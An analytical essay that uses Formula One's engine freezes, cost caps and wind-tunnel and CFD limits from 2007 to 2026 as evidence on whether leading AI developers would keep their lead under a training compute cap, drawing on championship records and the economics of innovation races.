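# Formula One engine freezes and budget caps as evidence on whether leaders keep their lead under an AI training cap

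## The limits Formula One has imposed and how a lead is measured

Formula One is the highest class of open-wheel, single-seater motor racing. Up to twelve teams design their own cars to a common set of rules and race them at Grands Prix each year. Since 2007 the sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), has used those rules to restrict how far and how fast teams can improve their cars. It has frozen engine designs for years at a time, capped team spending, and limited the use of wind tunnels and computer simulations of airflow.

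That history bears on whether today's leading AI developers would stay ahead under a training compute cap, which would set the same maximum number of computing operations for every developer to use in training one model. A cap would remove whatever part of their lead comes from larger training runs. They would keep their researchers, data and methods. Those advantages might keep them in front, or rivals might copy them within a year or two. Answering the question directly would require a cap that had been in force for several years, so for now the evidence has to come from fields where competitors already work under common limits.

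Formula One is a candidate for comparison with AI because outsiders can see much of what they need. The FIA publishes its regulations with dates and issue numbers, the competitors are few enough to follow one by one, and race results are public. The spending limit also has a similar purpose, since the FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) list competitive balance as one of its objectives. That purpose also weakens the evidence, because a regulator that wants close racing may tighten the rules when one team is winning too much, and then the limits and the results are no longer independent. No published study appears to compare the two fields at length, so applying evidence from racing to AI models is an inference that still needs testing.

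### Who competes, and for what

The FIA's *General Regulatory Provisions* (2026) establish two world titles, one for drivers and one for constructors. A constructor is a team that designs its own car, and each team enters two cars. In a full-length race, the winner scores 25 points, second place 18 and third place 15, down to one point for tenth. The constructors' championship goes to the team whose two cars score the most points over the season, so it is a better guide to engineering than the drivers' title. It also brings in money. The Straits Times' *Mercedes complete F1 title double in Brazil* (2026) cites estimates that McLaren received $175 million for winning in 2025.

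Many constructors do not make their own engines. Since 2014 the engine has been part of a power unit, which combines a turbocharged combustion engine with electric motors and a battery, and only a handful of manufacturers build one. Mercedes and Ferrari race their own power units and also sell them to customer teams, which design the rest of the car themselves. If a customer team wins the constructors' championship, the engine supplier does not share the title. McLaren won in 2024 and 2025 with Mercedes power units, and the Mercedes team itself won no title in either year. The leader in engines may therefore not be the leader in whole cars.

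A car's speed depends on its power unit, aerodynamics, tyres and driver. The power unit determines how hard the car accelerates. From 2014 to 2025 the rules limited fuel flow to 100 kg an hour, so extra power had to come from efficiency. Honda's 2021 unit produced over 100 kW more than its 2015 unit at the same flow. Aerodynamics matters most in corners, where air flowing over and under the car presses it onto the road and lets it turn faster. The surfaces that produce this force also create drag, which slows the car on the straights. Tyres provide grip, but all teams have bought them from a single supplier since 2007, so teams differ only in how well they use them. The driver accounts for much of the remaining difference.

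### Frozen designs, capped spending and rationed experiments

A freeze fixes the design of part of the car. Once the FIA has approved a manufacturer's engine, a step known as homologation, the manufacturer may make only the changes that the rules list, such as repairs to parts that keep failing. An advantage that an engine has when the freeze begins will tend to last until it ends, though teams can still improve everything else. The 2026 power units are also subject to homologation, and according to PlanetF1's *Explained*, manufacturers may then make only specific upgrades, each with its own approval process.

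A cost cap limits how much a team can spend but lets the team choose what to improve. The FIA regulations for 2026 set the yearly cap at $215 million, before indexation, for a season of up to 24 races. The cap excludes several large items, including marketing, drivers' pay and the pay of the three other highest-paid employees, so a rich team can still outbid a poor one for a star driver or a chief designer. Makers of the 2026 power units have had a separate cap since January 2023 under the FIA's *Formula 1 Power Unit Financial Regulations* (2022), and a company that both runs a team and builds power units must stay within both caps.

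Formula One limits aerodynamic testing, which restricts how much a team can learn in a given time. Teams test aerodynamic ideas on scale models in wind tunnels and with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which simulates airflow on a computer. The FIA's *Operational Regulations* (2026) divide the year into six periods and limit the number of wind-tunnel runs, the hours the air is moving and the time a team may occupy the tunnel in each. A team may normally use only one tunnel in any twelve months. Its model may be no larger than 60% of full size, and the air may move no faster than 50 metres a second.

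For simulation, the FIA meters the computing itself. It counts the part of the work in which the program solves the equations of flow, and charges each run according to a formula:

Allocation unit hours = (processor cores × seconds of running time × clock speed in GHz) ÷ 3,600

A run on 1,000 cores at 3 GHz for one hour uses 3,000 units. A contractor's work for a team counts against that team's allowance, and the team must declare its hardware to the FIA in advance.

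This limit most resembles a compute cap of all the sport's limits, but it exempts some work on simulation methods. Teams may run simulations outside the allowance to improve those methods if they use either a car shape they simulated more than 30 months earlier or one that the FIA supplies to every team. A team can therefore keep getting more from each unit of computing while its allowance stays limited. The FIA also restricts a team's total computing over a period, whereas a training compute cap would limit the size of each training run.

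A limit can be the same for everyone or looser for those who are behind. The FIA gives lower-placed teams larger allowances for wind tunnels and airflow simulation. From 2026, its Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities (ADUO) scheme can also give manufacturers that are well behind extra changes to their engines and extra room under the spending cap. RACER's *F1 agrees more relief for struggling 2026 power unit manufacturers* (2025) sets out the scheme's terms. An equal cap on AI training would not give slower developers this kind of help.

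### Limits and champions from 2007 to 2026

The last column gives each season's winning margin, which is the champion's lead over second place as a percentage of the champion's points. "Tokens" are development tokens, the units of permitted engine change that the FIA used after the 2014 switch to hybrid power units.

| Seasons | Engine design | Spending and aerodynamic experiments | Constructors' champion (engine) | Winning margin (%) |
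|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | Frozen | No FIA spending cap | Ferrari (Ferrari) | 50, 12 |
| 2009 | Frozen; energy-recovery systems allowed | No FIA spending cap | Brawn (Mercedes) | 11 |
| 2010–2013 | Frozen | No FIA spending cap | Red Bull (Renault) | 9, 24, 13, 40 |
| 2014–2016 | New hybrid power units; changes limited by tokens | No FIA spending cap | Mercedes (Mercedes) | 42, 39, 39 |
| 2017–2020 | No tokens and no multi-season freeze | No FIA spending cap | Mercedes (Mercedes) | 22, 13, 32, 44 |
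| 2021 | No multi-season freeze | Team cost cap begins | Mercedes (Mercedes) | 5 |
| 2022 | Frozen in two steps, in March and September | Team cost cap | Red Bull (Honda-built) | 27 |
| 2023 | Frozen | Team cost cap; cap for makers of 2026 power units; rationed aerodynamic testing | Red Bull (Honda-built) | 52 |
| 2024–2025 | Frozen | Same as 2023 | McLaren (Mercedes) | 2, 44 |
| 2026 | New power units; approved designs with listed upgrades and ADUO | Team cost cap of $215 million; power-unit cap; rationed aerodynamic testing | Mercedes (Mercedes) | 21 (season unfinished) |

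The 2007 margin is misleading because the FIA excluded McLaren, Ferrari's main rival, from that year's constructors' championship over its possession of confidential Ferrari documents. Mercedes secured the 2026 title at the Brazilian Grand Prix on 8 November, as Mee (2026) reported in *Mercedes crowned 2026 F1 constructors' champion at Brazilian GP*. The 2026 margin is the one after that race, with three still to run.

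The third difficulty is when aerodynamic rationing began. PlanetF1's *FIA outlaws critical aerodynamic F1 testing until 2025 season* describes wind-tunnel limits in the sporting rules for 2023 and 2024, and a ban on any aerodynamic work for the 2026 cars before 2025. *FIA formalises ban on 2026 F1 aero testing* (Cooper, 2023) adds that a similar ban came before the new rules of 2022. Restrictions on aerodynamic work are therefore older than the table's first entry for them, so that column cannot reliably separate seasons with rationing from seasons without it.

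The same constructor kept the title in 13 of the table's 19 steps from one season to the next. During the two engine freezes, the champion kept its title six times out of nine. Between 2014 and 2021, when manufacturers had more freedom to develop their engines, Mercedes kept its title seven times out of seven. These counts don't support the idea that freezing engines locks in the champion. They are also only weak evidence against it, because one team made all seven defences in the freer period and because an engine freeze leaves the rest of the car open to change. In nine of the eleven seasons with frozen engines, the champion raced an engine that another company had built.

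The title has changed hands more often under the cost cap, but changes to the technical rules may be part of the reason. Champions kept their title in 11 of the 14 seasons up to 2021 and in only two of the five since. The FIA rewrote the technical rules for 2022 and again for 2026. A reset like this makes much earlier design work obsolete, so it can change the order even without a spending limit. Four of the six changes of champion came in the first season of a reset (2009, 2014, 2022 and 2026). The other two were Red Bull's first title in 2010 and McLaren's title in 2024, and of these only McLaren's came under the cost cap.

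### Convergence and lead persistence

The title column shows who finished first, but not by how much. Convergence is a shrinking performance gap between the leader and the rest. Lead persistence is the same competitor staying first from one season to the next. The gap can shrink while the same competitor stays first, though people often treat convergence and a change of leader as the same thing when they talk about a level playing field.

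Convergence and lead persistence are separate measures. In a hypothetical case, one team's car is 1.0 second a lap faster than its nearest rival in the first year of a new limit, 0.6 seconds faster in the second year and 0.2 seconds faster in the third. Over a 60-lap race, the team's advantage falls from a minute to 12 seconds. Four-fifths of the gap has gone, so convergence is strong, but 12 seconds is still a comfortable win. If the team takes the title in all three years, lead persistence is complete. In the opposite case, a different team leads each year by half a second a lap, so the gap never shrinks but no team keeps the lead.

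Luck matters more when the gap between cars is smaller. A slow tyre change or a driver's error can lose a team a race that it would still have won with a faster car, so convergence makes a change of leader more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

Lap times measure the gap between cars directly, but points measure it only roughly, because a win brings 25 points and second place 18 whether the cars finish a minute apart or a tenth of a second apart. In the invented case, the points table could look the same in all three years. A large margin in points may also reflect a small but consistent speed advantage, which is one reason to read the last column of the table with caution.

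Even so, the column includes cases where the size of a team's margin did not track whether it kept the title. Mercedes kept the title in 2021, but its winning margin fell from 44% of its points in 2020 to 5%. Red Bull had the largest margin of the period in 2023, at 52%, and lost the championship the next year. McLaren kept its title in 2025 while its margin grew from 2% to 44%.

Under a cap on AI training compute, lead persistence means that the leading developers stay ahead, and convergence means that their rivals get closer to them. For some purposes, convergence matters more. A government worried that one company might gain a decisive technical advantage would care about the size of the gap, and might not mind much which company was in front. An investor in the leading company would worry first about losing the lead.

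The 2026 season showed both convergence and persistence. Mercedes won the first six races under the new engine rules. By the autumn its rivals had caught up. Red Bull won three of the four races before Brazil, and Ferrari outscored Mercedes over those four, according to The Straits Times. Mercedes's early lead was still enough for the title. Toto Wolff, who runs the team, said afterwards that he did not think anyone could now repeat its eight championships in a row, and that three or four teams would compete for the next one. This is an informed guess, but a team principal who has just won has every reason to play down expectations for the following year.

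## What theory predicts when competitors face the same limit

Whether a shared limit narrows the gap between competitors depends on how much room for improvement remains, whether slower teams can copy faster ones, and who has more reason to try hard. Economists have studied this last factor mainly in patent races between companies.

### A model of closing the gap

Suppose the technical rules imply a fastest possible car, which no team has yet built. Each team's position is then the number of seconds a lap by which its car falls short of that ideal. Every season the team closes a fraction k of its remaining distance:

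Distance after the season = (1 − k) × distance before it

If k is 0.4, a team that starts 1.0 second from the limit is 0.6 seconds away after one season and 0.36 after two. It gains 0.4 seconds in the first season but only 0.24 in the second, because it has less time left to gain. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns.

In the table below, the leader starts 1.0 second from the ideal car and its rival starts 2.0 seconds from it. The last row is an exception because it has no ideal car. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from racing data.

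| Assumption | Gap at the start (seconds a lap) | After one season | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams have k of 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Better tools give the leader k of 0.5; the rival has 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Full freeze: k is zero for both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No ceiling: both gain 0.5 seconds every season | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When both teams have the same k, the gap shrinks because the rival has twice as far to go and so gains twice as much time. But the rival never gets in front, because it stays twice as far from the ideal as the leader. To overtake, it needs a higher k. With 0.5 against the leader's 0.4, it would take four seasons, as long as the 2022 rules lasted.

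Better tools slow the convergence but don't stop it. The gap would widen in the first season only if the leader's k were more than twice the rival's. A moderate advantage in skill is therefore not enough to keep the gap from shrinking when both competitors are approaching the same ceiling.

A full freeze preserves whatever gap existed on the day it began. A freeze on engines alone does this only for engines.

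Without a ceiling, the gap stays the same if both teams improve equally, but even a small difference in their rates of progress adds up. If the leader gained 0.6 seconds a season and the rival 0.5, a 1-second gap would grow to 1.3 seconds in three seasons. Copying could shrink the gap instead. If both teams gained 0.5 seconds a season from their own work, and the rival also copied enough to remove a quarter of the gap each season, the gap would fall from 1 second to 0.75, 0.56 and then 0.42.

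Competitors with equal inputs therefore converge only if returns diminish or rivals can copy the leader. The same would be true of AI developers under a training compute cap, whose progress would depend on getting more capability from each unit of compute.

A constant k is a simplification. In his work on disruptive innovation, Sood found that most technologies improve in spurts, with long periods of no progress between them. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, then regained the lead after almost 20 years through one substantial improvement. A racing team may likewise make no progress for a season and then cut half a second from its lap time at once, so a few seasons of results could differ greatly from the smooth figures in the table.

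### Why a challenger may try harder than the leader

The model takes k as given, but competitors choose how much to invest in improvement. Gilbert (2006) surveyed the economic theory in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and found that whether dominant companies or their challengers have more reason to invest depends on how discovery works and what the winner gets.

One argument for the challenger goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1962. A dominant company profits from its existing technology, and a new one would replace some of those profits. Suppose the company earns $60 million a year now and would earn $100 million with the new technology. Innovating is worth $40 million a year to it, but $100 million to a newcomer that earns nothing now. Economists call this the replacement effect.

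In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery argued the opposite. A dominant company also has to consider what it would lose if the newcomer innovated first. Suppose the old technology could still compete with the new one, so that if the newcomer won, the dominant company would earn $30 million a year and the newcomer $40 million. Winning is now worth $70 million to the dominant company, which would earn $100 million instead of $30 million, but only $40 million to the newcomer. The dominant company should therefore outspend the newcomer and keep its monopoly. This result holds only if the company that spends most is certain to win the patent, just as the highest bidder wins an auction.

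Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replaced that assumption with uncertain discovery. In her model, spending raises a company's success rate, h, but never guarantees a discovery. The probability that the company succeeds by time t is:

1 − e^(−ht)

With h of 0.5 a year, the company has a 39% chance of success within one year and a 63% chance within two. Reinganum considered innovations so large that the old technology no longer limits what the winner can charge. The winner then earns the same whether it is the old leader or a newcomer, so the leader has no extra reason to keep the newcomer out. An early discovery would also end the leader's profits from the old technology. Reinganum therefore concluded that the leader invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time.

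The conclusion depends on the size of the innovation. Gilbert notes that if the old technology remains a close substitute, it is easy to construct examples in which the leader invests more than twice as much as the challenger, even when discovery is uncertain. For innovations large enough to displace the old technology, Reinganum extended her argument to a series of discoveries, each better than the last, in *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (1985). In that model, every leader holds a temporary monopoly until a more inventive challenger replaces it.

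Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, tested these ideas on makers of computer disk drives. He found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's work predicts. He controlled for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when many new firms were entering. In both cases, a firm may have less reason to respond to any particular rival.

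Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied why established manufacturers in the same industry were slower than new entrants to move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He fitted a model of the companies' decisions to data from 1981 to 1998, then simulated what would have happened if they had ignored each incentive in turn. The risk of taking sales from their own older drives explained at least 51% of the delay. The established firms were slower even though innovation cost them less and they had a strong incentive to keep rivals out.

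Lerner's and Igami's results support Arrow and Reinganum, but both come from one fast-moving industry. Igami also compared established firms with entrants rather than the technical leader with those behind it. Gilbert's wider survey found that most tests do not show established firms shutting out rivals through research spending, though there were exceptions. In Germany, for example, entrants invested more in research than established firms did, but established firms spent more on licences for other people's technology.

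### What happens when past work still counts

In Reinganum's model, a company's chance of making a discovery depends only on what it is spending now, so ten years of research give it no advantage over a company that started yesterday. Among ten competitors with equal success rates, the leader would make the next discovery one time in ten, and less often if it invested less than the others. Formula One champions have kept their title far more often than that. Winning a title differs from making a discovery, but this record is hard to explain unless knowledge, money or skilled people carry over from one season to the next.

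When past work counts toward winning, a trailing competitor may give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that a follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. If it has no way to jump ahead, it drops out even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Gilbert compares the leader in such races to a boat that blocks the wind for those behind it, and so only needs to keep them from passing rather than go faster.

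Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, showed that accumulated knowledge can have the opposite effect. In his model, the chance of success depends on both current spending and past research. A leader can therefore spend less and rely on what it already knows, which gives the follower a chance to catch up by spending more. If each addition to knowledge is worth less than the one before, the follower always outspends the leader. If each addition is worth more, the follower outspends the leader only once it has built up enough knowledge of its own.

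A leader's existing business also affects how much it invests. Dawid, Keoula and colleagues (2020) modelled companies that compete in one market while trying to develop a new product. In their model, when investment costs are equal, the company with more knowledge outspends the other only if its share of the existing market is substantially smaller. A company ahead in both research and sales has less reason to keep investing.

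A competitor that is far behind may also attempt a different kind of innovation. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models two competing companies that can choose between two methods. The standard method usually works, but it costs the follower more the further it falls behind. The other, which Andrews calls "crazy", succeeds less often but costs the same at any distance. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method.

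Some evidence suggests that being far behind discourages effort. Gilbert describes a study in which Philippe Aghion and colleagues examined British firms between 1987 and 1993. Firms tended to innovate more when foreign competitors entered if their industry was keeping pace with American productivity growth. Firms in lagging industries did not, and some innovated less.

### Which assumptions fail under a spending cap

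Reinganum's and Doraszelski's results depend on competitors being free to choose how much to spend. If a leader and a challenger both spend right up to a cap, a challenger that wants to win more than the leader does still cannot invest more. The cap also stops the leader from protecting its position by outspending the challenger, which is what Gilbert and Newbery expected a leader to do. Lerner studied disk drive makers that had no common limit on research spending, so his finding does not carry over directly to capped teams.

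The incentives could still affect how teams use their money. A team can decide how to split its budget between this year's car and next year's, and whether to refine a proven design or try a new one. Some teams may also spend less than the cap allows. If a smaller team in that position finds a new sponsor, it can raise its spending while a leader already at the cap cannot, which gives it a chance to catch up. A cap on the size of AI training runs would restrict spending less than a budget cap does, since developers could still choose how much to spend on research.

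Other assumptions fit racing badly with or without a cap. The patent models assume that the winner gets exclusive rights to its discovery and that the leader can keep earning from its old technology until someone else succeeds. A champion that stopped developing its car would soon lose to rivals that kept improving theirs, so the replacement effect is probably weak in racing. Reinganum's result also requires an innovation to make competing technology obsolete, and a single improvement to one car usually doesn't do that to every other car.

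A cap doesn't erase what teams already know, so if two teams spend the same amount, the one that knows more keeps its advantage until old knowledge becomes obsolete. Suppose the leader has 100 units of useful knowledge and its rival has 50. Each team adds 20 units a year, and a fifth of what it knew at the start of the year becomes obsolete. The leader stays at 100, while the rival rises to 60, 68 and then about 74 over three years. The gap shrinks by a fifth every year, as it would in the lap-time model if k were 0.2 for both teams. A rule reset makes a larger share of knowledge obsolete, so it should reduce the leader's advantage faster than a spending cap does under stable rules.

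### Predictions for the racing record

The models and the arithmetic lead to six predictions about Formula One:

- During an engine freeze, differences in engine performance stay roughly constant until the freeze ends. If they shrink, the permitted exceptions must have mattered, or teams must have found ways to get more from the same hardware.
- Under stable technical rules, lap-time gaps shrink from season to season, and most quickly just after a reset. This could happen without any spending limit, so a smaller gap after 2021 would not be enough to show that the cost cap worked. Faster convergence than in earlier periods of stable rules would be better evidence.
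- Changes of champion cluster at rule resets, because equal development under stable rules brings a rival closer without putting it in front.
- When a cost cap begins, teams that had been spending above it lose ground to teams that can afford to spend up to it. The effect may take several seasons to appear, because the richer teams keep the knowledge and equipment they have already paid for.
- If extra testing or engine upgrades allow slower competitors to improve faster than the leader, the order changes even while the technical rules stay the same. Equal limits would produce fewer such changes.
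- Teams a long way behind either stop developing that year's car early or try riskier designs. If they take more risks, their results should vary more from year to year than those of teams near the front.

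## Engine freezes from 2007 to 2025

The FIA has never frozen engines completely. It fixed most of the V8 engine from 2007 to 2013, rationed changes to the new hybrid power units from 2014 to 2016, and froze the hybrids from 2022 to 2025. Manufacturers found ways to gain power under all of these rules.

Manufacturers don't publish their engines' power, so most of the figures below are estimates by rivals and journalists. Some come from people who were asking the FIA to change the rules. The figures are in brake horsepower (bhp). A gap of 30 bhp is about 22 kW, or roughly 4% of the power of a V8 from this period.

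### The V8 freeze

Formula One introduced 2.4-litre V8 engines in 2006, and the FIA froze their design for 2007 to save money. The rules had already left the engines little room to differ. The journalist Mark Hughes, in *Lessons from F1's last engine freeze*, lists limits on the angle between the two rows of cylinders, the width of each cylinder, and the engine's weight and centre of gravity. He writes that the engines of seven manufacturers were remarkably close in performance by the end of 2006.

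Under the FIA's *2007 Formula One Sporting Regulations* (2007), each manufacturer had to hand over an engine in October 2006 that had already completed two races. Over the winter, it could redesign specified parts, including the pistons, valves, camshafts and combustion chamber, all of which affect power, and deliver the final version by 1 March 2007. After that date, the FIA would approve a modified engine only if it was satisfied, after consulting the other suppliers, that the engine could compete fairly with the rest.

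Hughes says that the performance gap between engines was wider in 2007, under the freeze, than at the end of 2006, before it began, and that Renault had fallen well behind Mercedes and Ferrari. Some manufacturers had taken the freeze more literally than others. According to F1Technical's *The truth about the engine freeze*, Renault's team principal, Flavio Briatore, said his team was following the spirit of the rules, which was to cut costs. Ferrari's Aldo Costa pointed out that teams could still ask to change a component to make it more reliable or cheaper.

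A reliability fix can also add power. A stronger piston survives higher pressures, so engineers can run the engine harder. A manufacturer that wanted to make such a change had to ask the FIA, which sent any request it supported to the other teams so they could object. Mario Theissen, the head of BMW's team, said that everyone knew whether a change was really about performance (quoted in Dodgins, *The other F1 power struggle*).

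The freeze also left out many parts around the engine, including exhaust manifolds, oil tanks, fuel pumps and all the fluids. F1Technical reports that the oil companies supplying Ferrari and McLaren developed thinner lubricants to reduce engine friction. Such gains were small, but a manufacturer that had cut its engine department was poorly placed to find them.

Some engineers suspected that the starting point was unfair. They told Dodgins that during 2007 the FIA compared engines with the versions delivered in March, but had never checked that those versions were legitimate developments of the October ones. If so, a manufacturer could have made changes over the winter that were not on the list. The engineers offered no proof that anyone had. Theissen explained Renault's problem more simply, saying that the rules had allowed more changes in the first year than later, and that a manufacturer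 that missed that chance could not recover.

### How far behind Renault was

By the summer of 2008, one team estimated from its monitoring that the Renault engine was as much as 30 bhp behind the Ferrari, with the Mercedes close to the front. BMW's Theissen doubted that any two engines were more than 20 bhp apart. He told Dodgins that BMW's engine had gained less than 10 bhp in 18 months, excluding gains from the intake and exhaust. At that rate, Renault would have needed at least three years to make up 20 bhp, even if its rivals had gained nothing.

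Red Bull and its sister team, Toro Rosso, provided a more direct comparison because they raced essentially the same chassis with different engines, Renault for Red Bull and Ferrari for Toro Rosso. At the first timing point in qualifying at Valencia in 2008, the Toro Rossos reached 287.1 and 285.0 km/h, and the Red Bulls 281.1 and 280.9. Wing settings also affect top speed, and the cars had different drivers, so the engine may not explain the whole difference. But Toro Rosso finished the season ahead of Red Bull, the much better-known team.

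Rival teams then agreed to let Renault catch up. An FIA statement in Sky Sports' *Engine boost for Renault* announced unanimous agreement on a list of changes to the Renault engine for 2009, while every other engine stayed as it was. This exception to the freeze benefited one manufacturer and needed the consent of the competitors who stood to lose by it.

Complaints resumed within a year, this time about Mercedes. After the 2009 Italian Grand Prix, Red Bull's team principal, Christian Horner, pointed out that Mercedes-powered cars had taken six of the top seven places in qualifying. He warned that a freeze could preserve a competitive advantage, according to Autosport's *FIA agrees to engine re-equalisation*. The FIA's governing council responded on 21 September 2009, in a statement reproduced in F1Technical's *FIA allows engine re-equalisation*. It said teams could remove the difference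 in 2010 by reducing the power of the stronger engines, but not by upgrading the weaker ones.

That decision made equalisation much less likely. Autosport reported that the change would need the teams' agreement, and a team with the best engine had little reason to agree to make it worse. The decision also gave manufacturers less incentive to exaggerate a deficit, since doing so could not get them an upgrade.

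Autosport's *Renault allowed to make engine changes* reported that the FIA decided against equalising the engines in 2010 because it saw too little evidence of a large gap between them. It approved many changes that Renault had requested to save money or improve reliability. It rejected others that would have cut fuel consumption, on the grounds that their only purpose was performance. Horner had argued that Mercedes-powered cars would win all the races without some balancing, but his own Renault-powered team won the championship that year.

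Hughes writes that the V8s eventually became very closely matched and stayed that way until 2013. Once the FIA realised that some manufacturers had gained from reliability changes, it gave the others extra time to do the same. So the gap first grew and then shrank under rules meant to keep it fixed, and exceptions to those rules contributed to both changes. The later closeness may also be partly because Honda, BMW and Toyota had all quit by the end of 2009, which left fewer engines to compare.

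### Four titles with the weaker engine

Red Bull won every constructors' championship from 2010 to 2013 with the Renault V8. In the summer of 2010, Horner was still claiming that the engine had 20 to 30 bhp less than the Mercedes. His driver Mark Webber, quoted by RaceFans, said the team had worked especially hard on performance at circuits without many straights because it knew the car lacked power. He was speaking in Hungary, where the slow, twisting circuit suited the car.

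Horner's figure measured only peak power, and the Renault had other strengths. RaceFans noted that it was believed to use the least fuel. That mattered more from 2010, when the FIA banned refuelling during races. Each car then had to start with all its fuel, so a car that needed less was lighter and faster in the early laps. The power deficit still led Red Bull to try to buy Mercedes engines for 2010, but McLaren and Brawn, which already used them, blocked the deal.

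Most of Red Bull's advantage came from aerodynamics, which the freeze did not cover. Its designers, led by Adrian Newey, also directed exhaust gas towards the rear of the floor, where the fast-moving flow helped press the car onto the track. Renault then adjusted how the engine ran so that gas kept flowing when the driver lifted off the accelerator. This helped the car corner faster and required no change to the pistons or valves. The FIA restricted these systems for 2012, but Red Bull still won the 2012 and 2013 titles.

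Other teams with Renault engines did much worse. In 2013, when Red Bull won by its largest margin of the four years, Lotus finished fourth, Williams ninth and Caterham last. The engine freeze reduced the importance of engines, which benefited a team that was exceptionally good at aerodynamics instead of keeping the team with the best engine in front.

### Rationing changes to the hybrid engines

In 2014 the FIA introduced hybrid power units and restricted their development from the start. Mercedes began with a lead of up to 70 bhp over Renault and Ferrari, according to *F1 frontline with Mark Hughes*. Hughes argued that the FIA had made a basic mistake by combining a freeze with a new type of engine. First attempts at an unfamiliar technology are likely to differ widely in performance, whereas the V8s had become similar before the FIA froze them.

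A manufacturer could not change its 2014 engine during the season to gain performance. The FIA's *2015 Formula One Sporting Regulations* (2014) allowed exceptions, normally only for reliability, safety or cost, and called for evidence of failures where appropriate. Between seasons, manufacturers could use development tokens to make a limited number of performance changes.

The FIA divided the power unit into 42 functions and assigned each one, two or three tokens, for a total of 66. Redesigning the combustion system took three tokens, and changing the camshaft covers took one. A manufacturer with 32 tokens could use nine to redesign the combustion system, both halves of the turbocharger and the motor that recovers energy from the exhaust, and have 23 left.

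Tokens limited how many parts a manufacturer could change, but not how much power each change added or how much the manufacturer spent on it. Better engineers therefore still had an advantage, because a manufacturer that knew which part to redesign could gain more from three tokens than a rival that didn't could gain from ten.

Pitpass' *Honda free to develop PU in 2015* (2015) gives the original schedule, which would have cut the allowance almost to nothing by 2019. The FIA's *2017 F1 Technical Regulations* (2016) contain a more generous schedule, which kept the allowance at 32 for a second year and delayed the later cuts.

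| Season | Tokens in the original schedule | Tokens in the revised schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 32 | Not covered |
| 2016 | 25 | 32 |
| 2017 | 20 | 25 |
| 2018 | 15 | 20 |
| 2019 onwards | 3 a year | 15 a year, then 3 in each of the last two years |

The revised figures for 2017 and later never took effect, because the FIA abolished tokens first.

### The missing deadline of 2015

Everyone had expected manufacturers to use their 2015 tokens before the first race. Ferrari and Renault feared they could not close the gap to Mercedes in one winter and asked for permission to introduce upgrades during the season. This needed every manufacturer's consent, and Mercedes refused. Hughes thought the refusal quite justified and mentioned credible stories that Mercedes had already found another 60 bhp for 2015.

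Ferrari's technical director, James Allison, then noticed that the rules gave no date by which a manufacturer had to submit its 2015 engine. The FIA agreed. Its race director, Charlie Whiting, wrote in a note to the teams that manufacturers could use their 32 tokens at any time during the season, according to Racer's *FIA allows 2015 F1 engine upgrades* (2015).

The FIA at first excluded Honda, which was returning to the sport that year, and told it to submit a final design by 28 February, as the other three manufacturers had done a year earlier. After Honda objected, Whiting gave it the average number of tokens the others had left at the start of the season, rounded down. For example, if they had eight, seven and five left, Honda would get six.

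The new reading of the rules helped slower manufacturers by letting them respond to what they learned during the season, but it gave Mercedes the same freedom. Ferrari, which had not won a race in 2014, won three in 2015, and Mercedes won the other 16.

### Whether tokens protected Mercedes

The FIA removed tokens from 2017 as part of a package intended to bring engine performance closer together, according to *FIA confirms revised engine regulations for 2017* on Formula One's website. The package also added limits on the weight, dimensions and materials of parts. Fabrice Lom, the FIA's head of powertrain, said in the FIA's *Discovering 2017 engine rules* (2016) that one of the package's four aims was to help performance converge. In *F1 to scrap power unit token system from 2017*, Renault's Cyril Abiteboul gave the same reason for agreeing to drop tokens.

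Mercedes won all three constructors' titles under the token system and the first five after it ended, which suggests that tokens were not the main reason it stayed in front. Its dominance did weaken, from 51 wins in 59 races between 2014 and 2016 to 51 in 79 between 2017 and 2020. Over the same periods, its average championship lead over the runner-up fell from 40% of its own points to 28%.

That decline is consistent with tokens having slowed the other manufacturers, but it has at least two other explanations. The FIA changed the aerodynamic rules for 2017, which gave rivals a chance to catch up outside the engine. And diminishing returns might have closed the gap anyway.

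Estimates of engine power show the same convergence. In his article on the V8 freeze, Hughes says that by the end of 2019 Mercedes, Renault and Honda were within as little as 12 bhp of each other, and that Ferrari had been up to 25 bhp ahead of the next best. In 2014 the gap had been as large as 70 bhp. His figures don't show how much of the gap closed before tokens ended, so we can't tell from them whether tokens delayed the convergence. By his estimates, Mercedes won the 2019 title without the most powerful engine.

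Free development, which had allowed rivals to catch Mercedes, then allowed Mercedes to pull away again in a single winter. Mercedes responded to Ferrari with an extensive development programme and began 2020 with much more power, while new FIA directives reduced Ferrari's power by about 65 bhp. Restrictions introduced during the pandemic kept these differences in power in place for the season, and Ferrari fell from second in the 2019 championship to sixth in 2020.

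Mercedes never owed its lead to the engine alone. In 2014 it also supplied Williams, McLaren and Force India, which finished third, fifth and sixth, and the Mercedes team scored more than twice as many points as Williams. Red Bull finished second with a Renault engine and won three races. The Mercedes engine still mattered a lot, since Williams finished ninth with Renault power in 2013 and third in 2014 after switching to Mercedes.

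The token system probably slowed Mercedes's rivals somewhat. But Mercedes won five more titles after the system ended, which doesn't fit the claim that tokens kept it ahead.

### Why Red Bull wanted a freeze

In October 2020 Honda announced that it would leave Formula One at the end of 2021. Red Bull, which used Honda's engines, wanted to take over the designs rather than become a customer of Mercedes, Ferrari or Renault. But it had never developed an engine, and it did not want to pay to compete with three car manufacturers on engine development. A freeze would end that competition, and the teams voted unanimously for one in February 2021.

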